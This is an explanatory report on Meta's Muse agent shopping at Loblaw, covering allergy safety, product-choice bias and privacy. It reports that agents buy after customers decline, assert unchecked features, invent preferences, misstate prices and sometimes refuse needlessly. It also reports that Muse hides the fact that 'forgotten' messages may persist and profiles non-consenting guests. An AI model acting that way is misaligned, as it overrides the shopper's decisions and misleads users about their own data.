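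The models scored between 76% and 95% when they had to recover a single fact, but only 36% to 64% when a request conflicted with a personal constraint, such as someone with diabetes asking to buy chocolate. In those cases, the model had to choose whether to go ahead, warn, ask, suggest something else or refuse. The researchers ran each case three times, and no model earned full marks in all three runs on more than 5% of these requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model tested, did so on 4.8%.

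The 95% figure overstates the chance of anaphylaxis, because the model could also lose marks for failing to cite the right evidence or for being too cautious. In 38% of the failures on these requests, the model did not properly recognize the constraint, while 14% were unnecessary refusals and 9% were unsafe actions. An allergy the shopper states outright is also easier to recognize than one hidden in a calendar. But the inconsistency is worrying for groceries, because a household places similar orders every week and needs the same answer every time.

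Newer and stronger models have a similar weakness. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone with 26 apps and a record of the user's past activity. Each request left out some details. The agent could infer some from the record but had to ask the user for others. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions, such as making a reservation, but got everything right, including the user's wishes, in 47.7% of tasks.

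A large part of the problem was that the agents didn't ask enough questions. Claude Opus 5 asked for only 44% of the details that it could not have known otherwise, and the other six agents asked for fewer. For a dinner party, those details include whether anyone new is coming and what they can't eat. The agents did better when given a separate step for clarifying questions, though they also asked more unnecessary ones. A shopper can add that step by telling Muse to ask about allergies before it plans any meal for guests.

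Dedicated memory software can help an AI agent remember more without improving its recommendations. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), agents with such software scored 119 on remembering, compared with about 66 for language models without it. On making recommendations, the agents scored 138, slightly below the language models' 145 to 153.

Models can also use memories where they don't belong. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models with stored facts about a user and found a median failure rate of 53% on cases designed to test whether a model would bring up those facts in an unrelated topic. With allergies, this mistake is better than forgetting, but a shopper who gets a sesame warning about dish soap may soon stop reading the warnings.

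#### A grocery agent in commercial use

The best evidence from an actual grocery service comes from the delivery company DoorDash, whose shopping agent consists of several smaller agents working together. In *Build, Judge, Optimize*, Herrera, Sheth and colleagues (2026) adjusted the instructions for all of these agents at once, instead of one at a time, and tested the result on 238 conversations. The shopping agent passed 87.0% of checks on personalization and context, up from 80.2%, partly because the coordinating agent became better at passing the customer's preferences to the agents that needed them.

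This score covers favourite stores, brands and earlier remarks as well as diets, so it isn't an error rate for allergies. The scoring scheme itself is revealing. An incomplete cart fails the whole conversation, whereas a missed dietary preference costs four points out of 100. That makes sense for someone who is trying to eat less bread, but it would be a terrible way to score an allergy. (Serious cases may also count under a separate safety heading, where the agent passed 88% of checks.)

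### Experiments on allergies and diets

Besides remembering an allergy, a model has to identify which foods are dangerous. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* summarizes a study by Niszczota and Rybicka in which early versions of ChatGPT usually excluded the right foods from diets for people with allergies but made some critical errors, such as putting almond milk in a nut-free diet. *Med-Diet* reports that the study examined 56 such diets. *Med-Diet* also found that GPT-4o, a later model, suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid.

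Current models will probably recognize that almonds are nuts, but they can have more trouble with prepared foods, whose ingredients aren't obvious from the name. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* compared four chatbots' meal plans for people on dialysis. Between 20% and 70% of the plans, depending on the chatbot, incompletely described a food made from several ingredients, for example by recommending a flan without listing its ingredients, which a person with an allergy needs to know.

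*OmniFood-Bench* (2026) tested how well models that can interpret pictures advise people with diabetes, kidney disease, obesity or high blood lipids. The models chose the correct answer from three options between 20% and 46% of the time, while guessing would score about 33%. In some cases, Gemini 3 Flash correctly estimated that a burger was high in fat but failed to tell a patient with high blood lipids to avoid it. These conditions require judgements about amounts, which is harder than checking an ingredient list for "sesame", so the scores probably understate how well the models would handle an allergy.

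Results are more encouraging for skin allergies. In *Using a Large Language Model Chatbot for Allergen Avoidance Counseling*, GPT-4 recommended products to people with these allergies. About 79% of its answers were valid and under 2% were invalid, while many of the rest didn't properly answer the question. Repeating the same request raised the valid share to 83%. A household makes many purchases in a year, so even an error rate under 2% could lead to some mistakes.

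### How small errors add up over a year

Suppose a household buys five risky items a week, meaning products for which a failed check would put the allergen in the basket. Muse then has to make 260 checks a year. Suppose also that it misses one in 1,000, and that each miss is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one check safely is 0.999, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself 260 times:

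1 − 0.999^260 ≈ 0.23

The household therefore has about a 23% chance of at least one miss during the year. This estimate depends heavily on the rate of one in 1,000, which is invented.

| Assumed miss rate | Chance of at least one miss in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 93% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.26% |

To keep the yearly chance below 1%, Muse could miss no more than about one check in 26,000.

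Real misses would be correlated. Many households buy the same crackers every week, and if the catalogue lists the wrong ingredients for them, Muse will get them wrong every time. If a household buys the same five products every week for a year, and each product's record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of any mistake drops to about 0.5%. But an unlucky household would receive the dangerous product 52 times. Losing the allergy note would be worse, because it would affect all five items in the same order.

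A miss also may not lead to an allergic reaction, because somebody may notice the sesame first. If a person reads every package at home and catches 19 out of 20 of Muse's mistakes, the chance that at least one goes unnoticed in a year falls from 23% to about 1.3%.

### Is Muse safer than reading labels alone?

There is a good argument that Muse could be relied on to remember a food allergy. People read small print in a hurry, often while distracted, and they skip the labels on products they buy often, so they can miss a change in ingredients. Muse can check the 40th item as carefully as the first. It can also remember the allergy of a guest the shopper hasn't seen since last Christmas, and notice that a recipe calls for tahini before the shopper buys anything.

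A person who orders groceries online without Muse relies on the same product data and faces the same substitutions. Muse adds a check for that shopper, provided they still read the ingredients themselves.

But the shopper may stop reading labels after a long run of safe orders, when checking could start to feel pointless. Suppose a careful reader misses one dangerous product in 200. If Muse misses one in 1,000 and the two make unrelated mistakes, both will miss only one in 200,000. If the reader stops checking, the rate goes back to one in 1,000, which is still better than the reader alone. But if Muse misses one in 50, a household that relies on it will miss four times as many dangerous products as the reader would have missed alone. These rates are also invented. Nobody has published the real rate for Muse, and it would have to be measured using the Loblaw connection, since another store's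 catalogue could have better or worse data.

A useful trial would have shoppers with allergies shop from the same lists by reading labels, by relying on Muse, and by doing both. The lists should include hard cases, such as "may contain" warnings, recently changed recipes, allergies mentioned months earlier, and guests with different restrictions. Researchers would have to inspect the delivered bags, because unsafe items can arrive even when the online basket was correct. They should also record how often Muse rejects safe food, since an agent could get a perfect safety score by rejecting most foods.

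The trial would have to be large. By a common statistical rule of thumb, researchers need about 3,000 independent checks without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. Brown and colleagues used 1,463 requests involving personal constraints, so even a perfect score couldn't have shown a failure rate that low. Showing a rate below one in 26,000 would take about 78,000 checks without a failure, or a year of groceries for 300 households that each buy five risky items a week. Loblaw and Meta could collect that many fairly quickly if they recorded customers' allergies, the products delivered and the mistakes customers found.

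## How well do AI agents choose products for a shopper?

In experiments, AI agents usually find a product that meets a simple condition, such as a certain brand or a maximum price. They are less reliable at picking the best value among similar products. In a test of whole baskets, the strongest agent got everything right only 61% of the time. None of these experiments tested Muse Spark, and most used simulated stores, so their error rates may not apply to Muse.

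### What makes a choice good?

A good choice meets the shopper's stated limits, such as a budget or an allergy, and fits their preferences, including any they didn't repeat this time. It should also be good value, meaning the store has no cheaper product that suits the shopper just as well.

Suppose a shopper asks for "a box of plain oat cereal, under $7", and the store returns three invented listings in this order:

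| Position | Cereal | Size | Price | Price per 100 g | Rating | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning Hoops | 350 g | $5.25 | $1.50 | 4.5 | Sponsored |
| 2 | Store-brand oat rings | 400 g | $4.00 | $1.00 | 4.3 | None |
| 3 | Big Bowl Oats | 750 g | $6.75 | $0.90 | 4.4 | None |

All three cereals meet the $7 limit. An agent that favours the top of the list would buy Morning Hoops, whose maker has paid for that position. A box of Morning Hoops costs $1.25 more than the store brand and holds 50 g less, so it's a poor choice unless the household prefers the taste. An agent that looks for the lowest price would buy the store brand, and one that compares unit prices would buy Big Bowl Oats.

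The lowest unit price isn't always the best value either. If the household throws away more than a tenth of the big box, it pays more for each gram it eats than it would with the store brand. The agent can calculate unit prices if the catalogue lists the sizes, but to judge value it also needs an estimate of how much cereal the household eats.

### How position, price and labels affect the choice

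The most detailed experiment on these effects is *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The researchers built a mock store that showed eight products in two rows of four. They used Amazon listings from eight categories, including toilet paper and toothpaste, and randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose a product for a typical person.

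Position had a large effect on which products the agents chose. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, while Gemini somewhat favoured the right. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but a price increase of only about 17% for Gemini.

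The next table shows how other changes would affect a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The price figures are derived from the study's estimates of each model's price sensitivity.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label from the store | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
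| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models were somewhat less likely to choose advertised products, but much more likely to choose those the store recommended. A difference of a tenth of a star in rating also affected their choices much more than a 10% difference in price, and few shoppers would consider that sensible when buying cereal.

#### What this could mean for the cereals

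The researchers summarized each model's behaviour with an equation that gives every product a score. The chance that the model picks a product is e^score for that product, divided by the sum of e^score for all the products. With Claude Sonnet 4's estimates, and leaving out position, the scores relative to the store brand are:

Morning Hoops: −1.623 × ln(5.25 ÷ 4.00) + 4.913 × 0.2 − 0.135 ≈ 0.41

Big Bowl Oats: −1.623 × ln(6.75 ÷ 4.00) + 4.913 × 0.1 ≈ −0.36

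In each line, the first term is the effect of the price and the second is the effect of the rating. The −0.135 is the penalty for the "Sponsored" label. The store brand's score is 0, so the chance of picking Morning Hoops is:

e^0.41 ÷ (e^0.41 + e^0 + e^−0.36) ≈ 47%

The store brand gets 31% and Big Bowl Oats 22%. Morning Hoops, which has the highest unit price, is therefore the most likely choice, even before counting the advantage of being listed first. If all three had the same rating, the store brand would lead with 50% and Morning Hoops would drop to 28%.

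This is a rough illustration because the experiment didn't include cereal and the equation has no separate term for package size. It treats a 750 g box at $6.75 as just an expensive box.

#### Do the effects persist without a web page?

Product position still affected the models' choices when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain ranked list of product data, which is closer to the catalogue records Muse probably reads from Loblaw. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first product, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. The "Overall Pick" label also kept its large effect.

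Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", though some of the position effect remained. A shopper who cares about price should therefore say so in the request.

The models did much better when only one answer was correct. The newest ones made almost no mistakes when the researchers asked for a particular brand or colour, or for a product within a budget. When the products differed only in price and the gap was small, GPT-4.1 still missed the cheapest about 9% of the time. Such mistakes cost little, since a 1% saving on a $4 box of cereal is four cents.

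These results can change when a company updates its model. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to the top one. A test of Muse would therefore need repeating after each major update to Muse Spark.

#### Newer experiments

More reasoning seems to reduce the effect of a product's position on an agent's choice. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers across 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people do, and a low position lowered a product's chance of inspection less than it does with people. The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models did little reasoning before they answered. Meta hasn't said how much reasoning Muse does to choose a cereal, and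 Muse might reasonably save its longest reasoning for harder tasks.

Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested 17 agents in more than 80,000 shopping experiments. They found that ratings, prices, psychological nudges and the order of the products largely determined what the agents chose. People were far less sensitive to all of these.

Claims in a product's description can have similar effects. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equally good products and added a sentence to one product's description. They raised that product's price until each model chose it only half the time. The price increase measures how much the sentence is worth to the model.

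For GPT-4o, a claim that a pair of headphones was a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 pair. A recommendation from audio experts was worth 19.8%, but a warning that only a few were left was worth 1.6%. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth only 1.8% and the expert recommendation 1.6%.

If GPT-4o treated groceries the same way, it could pay about 52 cents more for a $4 box of cereal labeled a best seller. That can be rational, because popularity can be a sign of quality. But the models couldn't check the claim, and many cereal boxes carry some kind of promotional claim.

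Buecheler and colleagues also found that GPT-4o picked the first of two products in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the two were otherwise similar. Price had little effect on some smaller models' choices. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o mini chose the more expensive one 35% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. These are mostly older models, and the study covered only headphones and coffee machines.

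Sellers can use such tendencies to their advantage. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, researchers had another AI model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Three quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but one for a toilet paper raised that product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases by 15 percentage points.

### Can an agent fill a whole basket?

Choosing one cereal is much easier than buying a week's food, because the products in a basket have to work together and fit within one budget. Few experiments have tested complete grocery orders. *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, comes closest, with a test in a simulated online store and takeaway service.

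Each of its 291 tasks asked for several products that belong together, such as a phone and its accessories or a meal for a group. At least 45 tasks involved meals, drinks or party food. The agent could pass with any suitable basket, but it had to search for the products, choose the best coupon or combination from five or six, and stay within a budget that included delivery.

| Agent | Products met the request | Total met the budget | Everything right |
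|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.8% | 86.3% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 83.5% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.8% | 87.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.1% | 80.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 with its thinking mode off | 64.9% | 61.9% | 14.4% |

A household might be satisfied with some of the baskets that failed. To get everything right, an agent also had to find the best legal combination of coupons and report every price correctly. Some tasks gave a target range for spending, so an agent could miss the budget by spending too little.

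Small errors add up in a long order. The agents failed any single requirement only about 5% to 7% of the time, but the average task had nearly 11 requirements. If mistakes are independent, an agent that meets each requirement 95% of the time will meet all 11 only about 57% of the time. On the same assumption, an agent that gets each item right 99% of the time would complete a 30-item grocery order without a mistake only about 74% of the time. Many of those mistakes would be minor, such as the wrong flavour of yogurt, and the shopper could correct them before paying.

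The agents had the most trouble with requirements that linked several products, followed by quantities. In a grocery order, such an error might be buying eight burgers but six buns. Some models also struggled with arithmetic. With thinking mode on, Qwen3.6-27B used the calculator about once per task instead of four times, made more calculation errors, and completed 5% of tasks instead of 12%. An agent should use a calculator for the total, even if it reasons well.

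#### Why agents choose the wrong products

A common mistake is to assume that a product has a feature without checking. *Shopping Companion* (2026) examined 69 shopping tasks that GPT-5 had failed. In 27 of them, the model had claimed something it hadn't confirmed, usually because it had guessed a feature, such as "pet-safe", from the product's title. With groceries, an agent could assume that a loaf called "Harvest Grain" is whole wheat.

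Models can also get the price wrong. *AgenticShop* (2026) found that models with web search sometimes described a product as within budget when its actual price was too high. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), an agent looking for a T-shirt under $50 had two options and no price for either. It chose the one from Walmart partly because Walmart was "more likely to have under-$50 pricing". That was a sensible guess, but a shopper would want the agent to check the page. Similarly, an agent could assume that everything is cheaper at a discount store such as No Frills and overlook a sale at a conventional supermarket.

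Some agents buy too hastily. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), nearly 80% of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at the purchase step came from buying without confirming the details or after the simulated customer had said no. Muse's approval request should prevent such mistakes if the shopper reads the basket.

People don't always find the right products either. In *ShoppingComp* (2025), human experts scored 30 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 18 on a measure that penalizes both missing the right products and including wrong ones. The gap was wider on questions of product safety, where the experts passed 77% of the checks and GPT-5.2 passed 35%. This suggests that a shopper should be more willing to let an agent choose paper towels than a baby's first solid food.

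### How remembered brands affect the choice

An agent that remembers brands can save a shopper a lot of effort. If Muse knows which cereal and milk a household buys, the shopper can ask for "the usual cereal and milk" and doesn't have to reject the same unwanted brand every week. Memory can also capture tastes that ratings can't, such as that a child will eat only Morning Hoops and not the cheaper store brand.

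But a remembered brand can keep the shopper from seeing cheaper products. In the MIT Media Lab's experiments, agents treated user preferences such as a tight budget almost as hard rules. If Muse treated a favourite brand the same way, it might search only for Morning Hoops and leave out the store-brand oat rings. For a household that eats 400 g of cereal every two weeks, the difference between $1.50 and $1.00 per 100 g is $52 a year. Similar differences across ten products could add up to several hundred dollars a year.

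This could hurt Loblaw's own brands, such as No Name, if shoppers already prefer national ones. It could also help them, because once Muse has stored No Name pasta as a household's usual choice, it might keep choosing No Name even when another brand is on sale for less.

Agents also make mistakes with shoppers' preferences. *ShopSimulator* found that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored a shopper's known preferences and sometimes applied them too strictly. In *Shopping Companion*, GPT-5 failed seven of the 69 tasks because it invented a preference.

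An agent that learns from past orders could also treat its own choices as the shopper's preferences. Suppose Muse picks Morning Hoops because it is at the top of the list, and the shopper approves the basket without giving the cereal much thought. Muse could store Morning Hoops as the household's brand and buy it every month. Meta hasn't said whether Muse learns brands from orders, but the shopper can ask which brands it has stored and correct any that are wrong.

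Telling Muse how much a brand matters also helps. For example, a shopper could write, "Always buy this coffee. I like Morning Hoops, but show me any similar cereal that costs at least 20% less per 100 g." This makes the coffee a firm rule but still asks Muse to look at other cereals.

### How does Muse rank products?

Meta hasn't published how Muse chooses among similar groceries, and Loblaw hasn't published how its catalogue ranks them. Both probably affect which product Muse picks. If a search for cereal returns 10 of the store's 60 cereals, Muse has to choose from those 10 unless it searches again.

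Advertising labels could also affect what the agent chooses. The models in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* were slightly less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored, which offset a little of the advantage of a paid position. If a store's catalogue put a paid product first without the label, that penalty would not apply. Nothing published shows whether Loblaw includes paid placements in the results it sends to Muse.

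A shopper can avoid some of these problems by asking Muse to list the three cheapest suitable cereals per 100 g, with their sizes and prices, before it adds one to the basket. A table makes it easier to notice a missing price or an unlikely size. The shopper could also occasionally search for cereal on the store's website to see whether Muse has missed something cheaper.

### Does Muse compare Loblaw with other grocers?

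Neither company has said that Muse compares Loblaw's prices with those of other Canadian grocers. Loblaw was the first Canadian retailer to connect, so Muse had no other Canadian grocer's catalogue to search on launch day. The items Muse picks as the best value may therefore be the best value only at one Loblaw store.

A Loblaw order is quite different from the markets some researchers have imagined. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, customers' agents can search among many businesses, contact the businesses' agents and possibly negotiate before paying. If Muse only looks at Loblaw's prices, it can't use a rival's lower price for strawberries.

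British shoppers may have more choice. Business Quarter described comparing offers as one use of Muse in Britain, where Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's and Ocado took part in the launch. It didn't say whether Muse can price the same basket at all three.

A Canadian can still ask Muse to check another grocer's website, such as Metro's or Sobeys', in its browser. This would probably be slower and less reliable than using a catalogue. The comparison has to cover the same sizes and include fees, since an $80 basket with free pickup is cheaper than a $76 basket with a $5 pickup fee. Having Muse first compare two of Loblaw's own banners, such as a discount store and a conventional supermarket, may be easier if both take part.

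## Who can see and use the shopper's data?

Meta's systems process much of what a shopper tells Muse, and Loblaw receives at least the contents of the order. Meta has promised to keep Muse conversations out of its advertising systems. For now, shoppers have to trust that promise, because Meta is still technically able to read the data. Neither company appears to have published a list of the data Muse and Loblaw exchange.

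### Where the data from one order goes

The shopper's messages to Muse about the souvlaki dinner contain the date, the $90 limit, the number of guests and Maya's sesame allergy. The order adds a store, a basket, a payment and perhaps a delivery address. The Loblaw column in this table is an inference from what a grocer needs to fill an order.

| Data | What Muse keeps | What Meta's models process | What Loblaw probably receives |
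|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The messages | The parts needed for each step | Nothing, unless Muse copies some of the wording into a search |
| Allergies and favourite brands | Notes in memory | Any notes that affect the menu or basket | Only hints, from searches and purchases |
| Basket | A record in the audit trail | Products, sizes and prices | Every item and quantity |
| Address | Any address the user has given | Probably enough to choose a store | The full address for delivery, less for pickup |
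| Payment | Login and card details, in the credential store | The total, but not the card number | A single-use card number if Link pays, or a card saved with Loblaw |

Muse keeps its copy of all this data on the user's Secure VM, which Sheasha calls the "system of record" for everything a person puts in Muse. The VM sends limited data to Muse Spark and some data for telemetry (automatic reports on how software is running, such as error counts).

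Limited data can still include an allergy, because Muse Spark needs the note about Maya to keep sesame off the menu.

Muse's phone apps and website connect directly to the VM. Sheasha doesn't list WhatsApp as a direct connection, so a message sent there probably passes through WhatsApp's systems first.

Loblaw doesn't need to know about the allergy, because Muse could request the ingredients of every pita and check them itself. But if Muse searches the catalogue for "sesame-free pitas", it gives Loblaw a strong hint. Purchases can also reveal a lot over time. For example, a household that buys only gluten-free bread probably includes someone with celiac disease.

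If the shopper signs in to a Loblaw account, Loblaw can add the order to a purchase history that may go back years. If the shopper doesn't sign in, paying with a single-use card makes the order harder to connect to that history, but a delivery address could still link them.

If the order goes through Link, Stripe also receives the agent's description of the purchase. If Muse mentioned "sesame-free pitas for a guest with an allergy" in that description, it would send health information to a payment company that has no use for it.

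Loblaw hasn't said whether it stores searches that don't lead to an order, whether it adds Muse orders to customers' existing profiles, or how long it keeps the searches or the orders. It also hasn't said whether Meta gives it the user's name or another identifier before checkout.

### Advertising and training

Meta said at launch that Muse doesn't share conversations or the data in a person's VM with Meta's ad systems. If Meta keeps this promise, telling Muse about a sesame allergy shouldn't lead to ads for sesame-free snacks on Instagram. The promise matters because Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising.

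Meta's promise about Muse doesn't cover Loblaw's own record of the order. Retailers often send Meta information about purchases to find out whether their ads worked. In January 2023, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that Home Depot had sent Meta purchase details and encoded email addresses of customers who asked for emailed receipts, without their valid consent. Nothing published suggests that Loblaw does this with Muse orders, but Meta's promise wouldn't rule it out.

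Users can also opt out of having Meta train its AI models on their interactions, which means Meta may use the interactions of anyone who doesn't. It makes sense to opt out before the first order, because a company can't easily remove data from a model it has already trained.

Meta also learns from Muse users through lessons that its agents share. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions and found that agents on different VMs "teach each other through shared lessons". The agents must first remove names and other identifying information. A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole, and that individual VMs don't share them directly with each other.

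Removing names from a lesson doesn't always make it anonymous. A lesson such as "people plan weekend dinners on Thursdays" is harmless, but if one described a family in a small town that eats halal food and has a child with a sesame allergy, neighbours might recognize them. It is unclear whether opting out of training also stops Muse from sharing lessons.

### Profiles of shoppers and their guests

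TIME found that Muse keeps profiles of the user and of people who appear in the user's chats or in messages and emails Muse has read, and updates them every hour. Muse records how these people met the user, their shared interests and disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the group. It also analyses the day's conversations every night.

Muse also tries to infer goals that users haven't mentioned and to work out which reminders they respond to. Its instructions give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m.

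Some of this information is useful. Muse needs a note about Maya's allergy to choose groceries, and a note that two guests aren't speaking could help with the seating plan. But an agent with data on when someone is easiest to persuade could also use it to sell them ice cream, though TIME did not report that Muse does this.

Maya may never have used Muse or agreed to a profile, and she can't read what Muse has written about her or tell it to forget the allergy. The Meta spokesperson didn't dispute TIME's findings, and replied that Muse remembers what matters to users, including information about others that they choose to share. That leaves the choice with the shopper, who may not have thought about it much, since connecting an email account to Muse also lets it read Maya's messages.

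#### What "forget" removes

Meta told TIME that the "forget" command keeps users in control. TIME found that the command doesn't necessarily erase the message where the user shared the information. Muse has instructions not to mention that the original message may still be visible.

A shopper who wants to remove Maya's allergy should therefore also look for the original message. Muse's file browser lets users read the files Muse writes, and they can ask for a copy. This is a good way to check what Muse has recorded about a guest, but TIME noted that many users may not know about it.

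#### Whose interests does an agent serve?

In *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, joked that Meta was marketing Muse to "collect as much data as possible" and warned that the word "agent" can mislead people. A human agent, such as a lawyer, often has a legal duty to act in the client's interest, but an AI agent doesn't have that duty just because a company calls it an agent.

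Who can see and use a shopper's data matters most when the companies' interests differ from the household's. A loyal human assistant who knew that a family would pay $9 for coffee wouldn't tell the store, but calling Muse an "agent" doesn't guarantee that it will withhold the same information.

Meta's launch statement partly addresses this criticism. Users choose which apps Muse can connect to and how much access it gets, and they can disconnect a service at any time. These controls let users limit what Muse collects, but they don't require Muse to put users' interests first.

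On 29 September, 11 days after Muse launched in Canada, Global News' *Meta’s AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears* reported similar concerns among experts about data privacy.

### Can Meta read the data?

Meta can probably see and use the shopper's data, although its policies restrict what it does with it. According to its launch statement, no other user's agent can reach a person's virtual machine, but that restriction doesn't stop Meta itself from reaching it. Some Meta employees have worried that Muse might be mixing up conversations between accounts, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

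A policy against access still leaves a company able to see the shopper's data. The company may well follow the policy, but it could also change it, hire someone who snoops, or have to give the police access. With a technical bar, only the shopper can unlock the data.

Policies still have some force, because a company can log access and discipline staff who break the rules, and a regulator may act if the company breaks a published promise. But outsiders have trouble checking what happens inside the company. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that technical measures provide stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that people can audit them. Tetali leads a team at OpenAI that builds such systems.

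#### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

Encryption can protect the note about Maya's allergy while it is stored on a disk or sent over a network. But *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, explains that a computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which exposes the data in the computer's memory. Whoever controls the machine could then read the note.

A trusted execution environment closes this gap with hardware that protects the data during processing. Before sending the key, the user's device can request a signed report from the hardware on which software is running. If the report doesn't match the approved software, the device doesn't send the key. Users still have to trust the hardware and whoever approves the software.

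Meta plans to offer this protection in a version of Muse called the Muse Confidential VM. Meta said in September that it would encrypt the whole VM, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". SiliconANGLE reported that each Confidential VM will run in a trusted execution environment and that users will manage the keys locally.

Meta already offers something similar for WhatsApp. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, Private Processing lets Meta AI process WhatsApp messages in an environment where Meta says it can't read them.

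#### Has the Confidential VM arrived?

It doesn't appear to have been released by early December 2026. Meta promised it for "later this year", TIME reported on 6 October that it wasn't yet available, and no release seems to have been announced since. Canadians who have ordered from Loblaw through Muse have therefore had to rely on Meta's policies.

When it arrives, shoppers should check whether it also protects the data that Muse sends to Muse Spark. If the VM is in a protected environment but the model isn't, Meta could still see Maya's allergy while the model plans the menu.

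If only the user holds the key, losing it could mean losing access to everything in the VM, including the family's allergy notes, unless Meta provides a safe way to recover the key. The Confidential VM won't change what Loblaw receives, because the store still needs the list of items to pack the order.

### What Canadian privacy law requires

Canada's main privacy law for businesses is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, or PIPEDA. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada appears before Standing Committee on Access to Information* (2026) summarizes three of its requirements. A business may collect, use or disclose personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. It must also obtain meaningful consent and be open about how it will use the information.

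Most people would probably find it appropriate for Muse to use a shopper's allergy to choose safe pitas, but using it to work out how much more the shopper would pay for them would be much harder to defend.

Meaningful consent requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. A shopper who mentions Maya's allergy expects Muse to remember it, but may not expect hourly updates to a profile of Maya's friendships and disputes. Maya's own consent is also an issue, because PIPEDA can apply to a company that stores information about her allergy, even though it generally doesn't apply to a friend who shares it for purely personal reasons. No Canadian regulator appears to have decided how this applies to Muse.

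#### Allergies as health information

Under PIPEDA, medical records are almost always considered sensitive, and any information can be sensitive in some contexts. Businesses should generally get express consent for sensitive information and must protect it more carefully. PIPEDA has no separate rules for allergies, but a diagnosed sesame allergy is likely to count as sensitive, while a dislike of sesame probably isn't. Muse may have trouble distinguishing the two if the shopper only writes "no sesame".

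Quebec, where Loblaw runs Maxi and Provigo stores, has its own privacy law for businesses. The law treats information as sensitive if its medical, biometric or otherwise intimate nature, or its context, gives people a high expectation of privacy. With some exceptions, a business needs express consent to use sensitive information for a new purpose or to share it with someone else. For example, if Muse stores a shopper's allergy to plan meals, Meta would generally need the shopper's express consent to share that information with Loblaw.

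Quebec also regulates profiling, which includes using personal information to assess someone's health, preferences or behaviour. A business that collects information with profiling technology must first tell the person about the technology and how to activate it. Muse's hourly profiles seem to fit this definition, but how the rule applies to them has not been tested.

#### Enforcement and the proposed new law

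The Privacy Commissioner can investigate a complaint under PIPEDA and recommend changes, but can't fine the company. Bill C-36, which the federal government introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace PIPEDA and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). Parliament Audit expects that the law won't take effect until around 2030 and that a different regulator will enforce it. *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also give people a right to delete their data.

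#### What regulators have said about Muse

No Canadian regulator appears to have issued a statement about Muse by early December 2026. Britain's privacy regulator, the ICO, issued one within days of the British launch. Its chief executive, Paul Arnold, said in *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that Meta had agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which the ICO will use to examine the technology, users' experiences and feedback as Muse develops.

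The ICO also told Meta before the launch that users and "the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public would include guests like Maya. But the scheme is voluntary, and the ICO enforces British law, so Canadians would benefit only if Meta made the same changes in Canada.

### Could the data affect what a shopper pays?

Personalized algorithmic pricing means using personal information about an individual or group to tailor the price or offer they see. Critics often call it surveillance pricing.

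Suppose two people order the same gluten-free bread from the same store at the same time. One has bought it every week for a year, so the store's software infers that this customer has celiac disease and will pay $7.50. The other usually buys ordinary bread and sees a price of $6.50. The regular customer pays $52 more over a year of weekly orders. The store could get the same result by charging everyone $7.50 and sending a $1 coupon only to the occasional customer.

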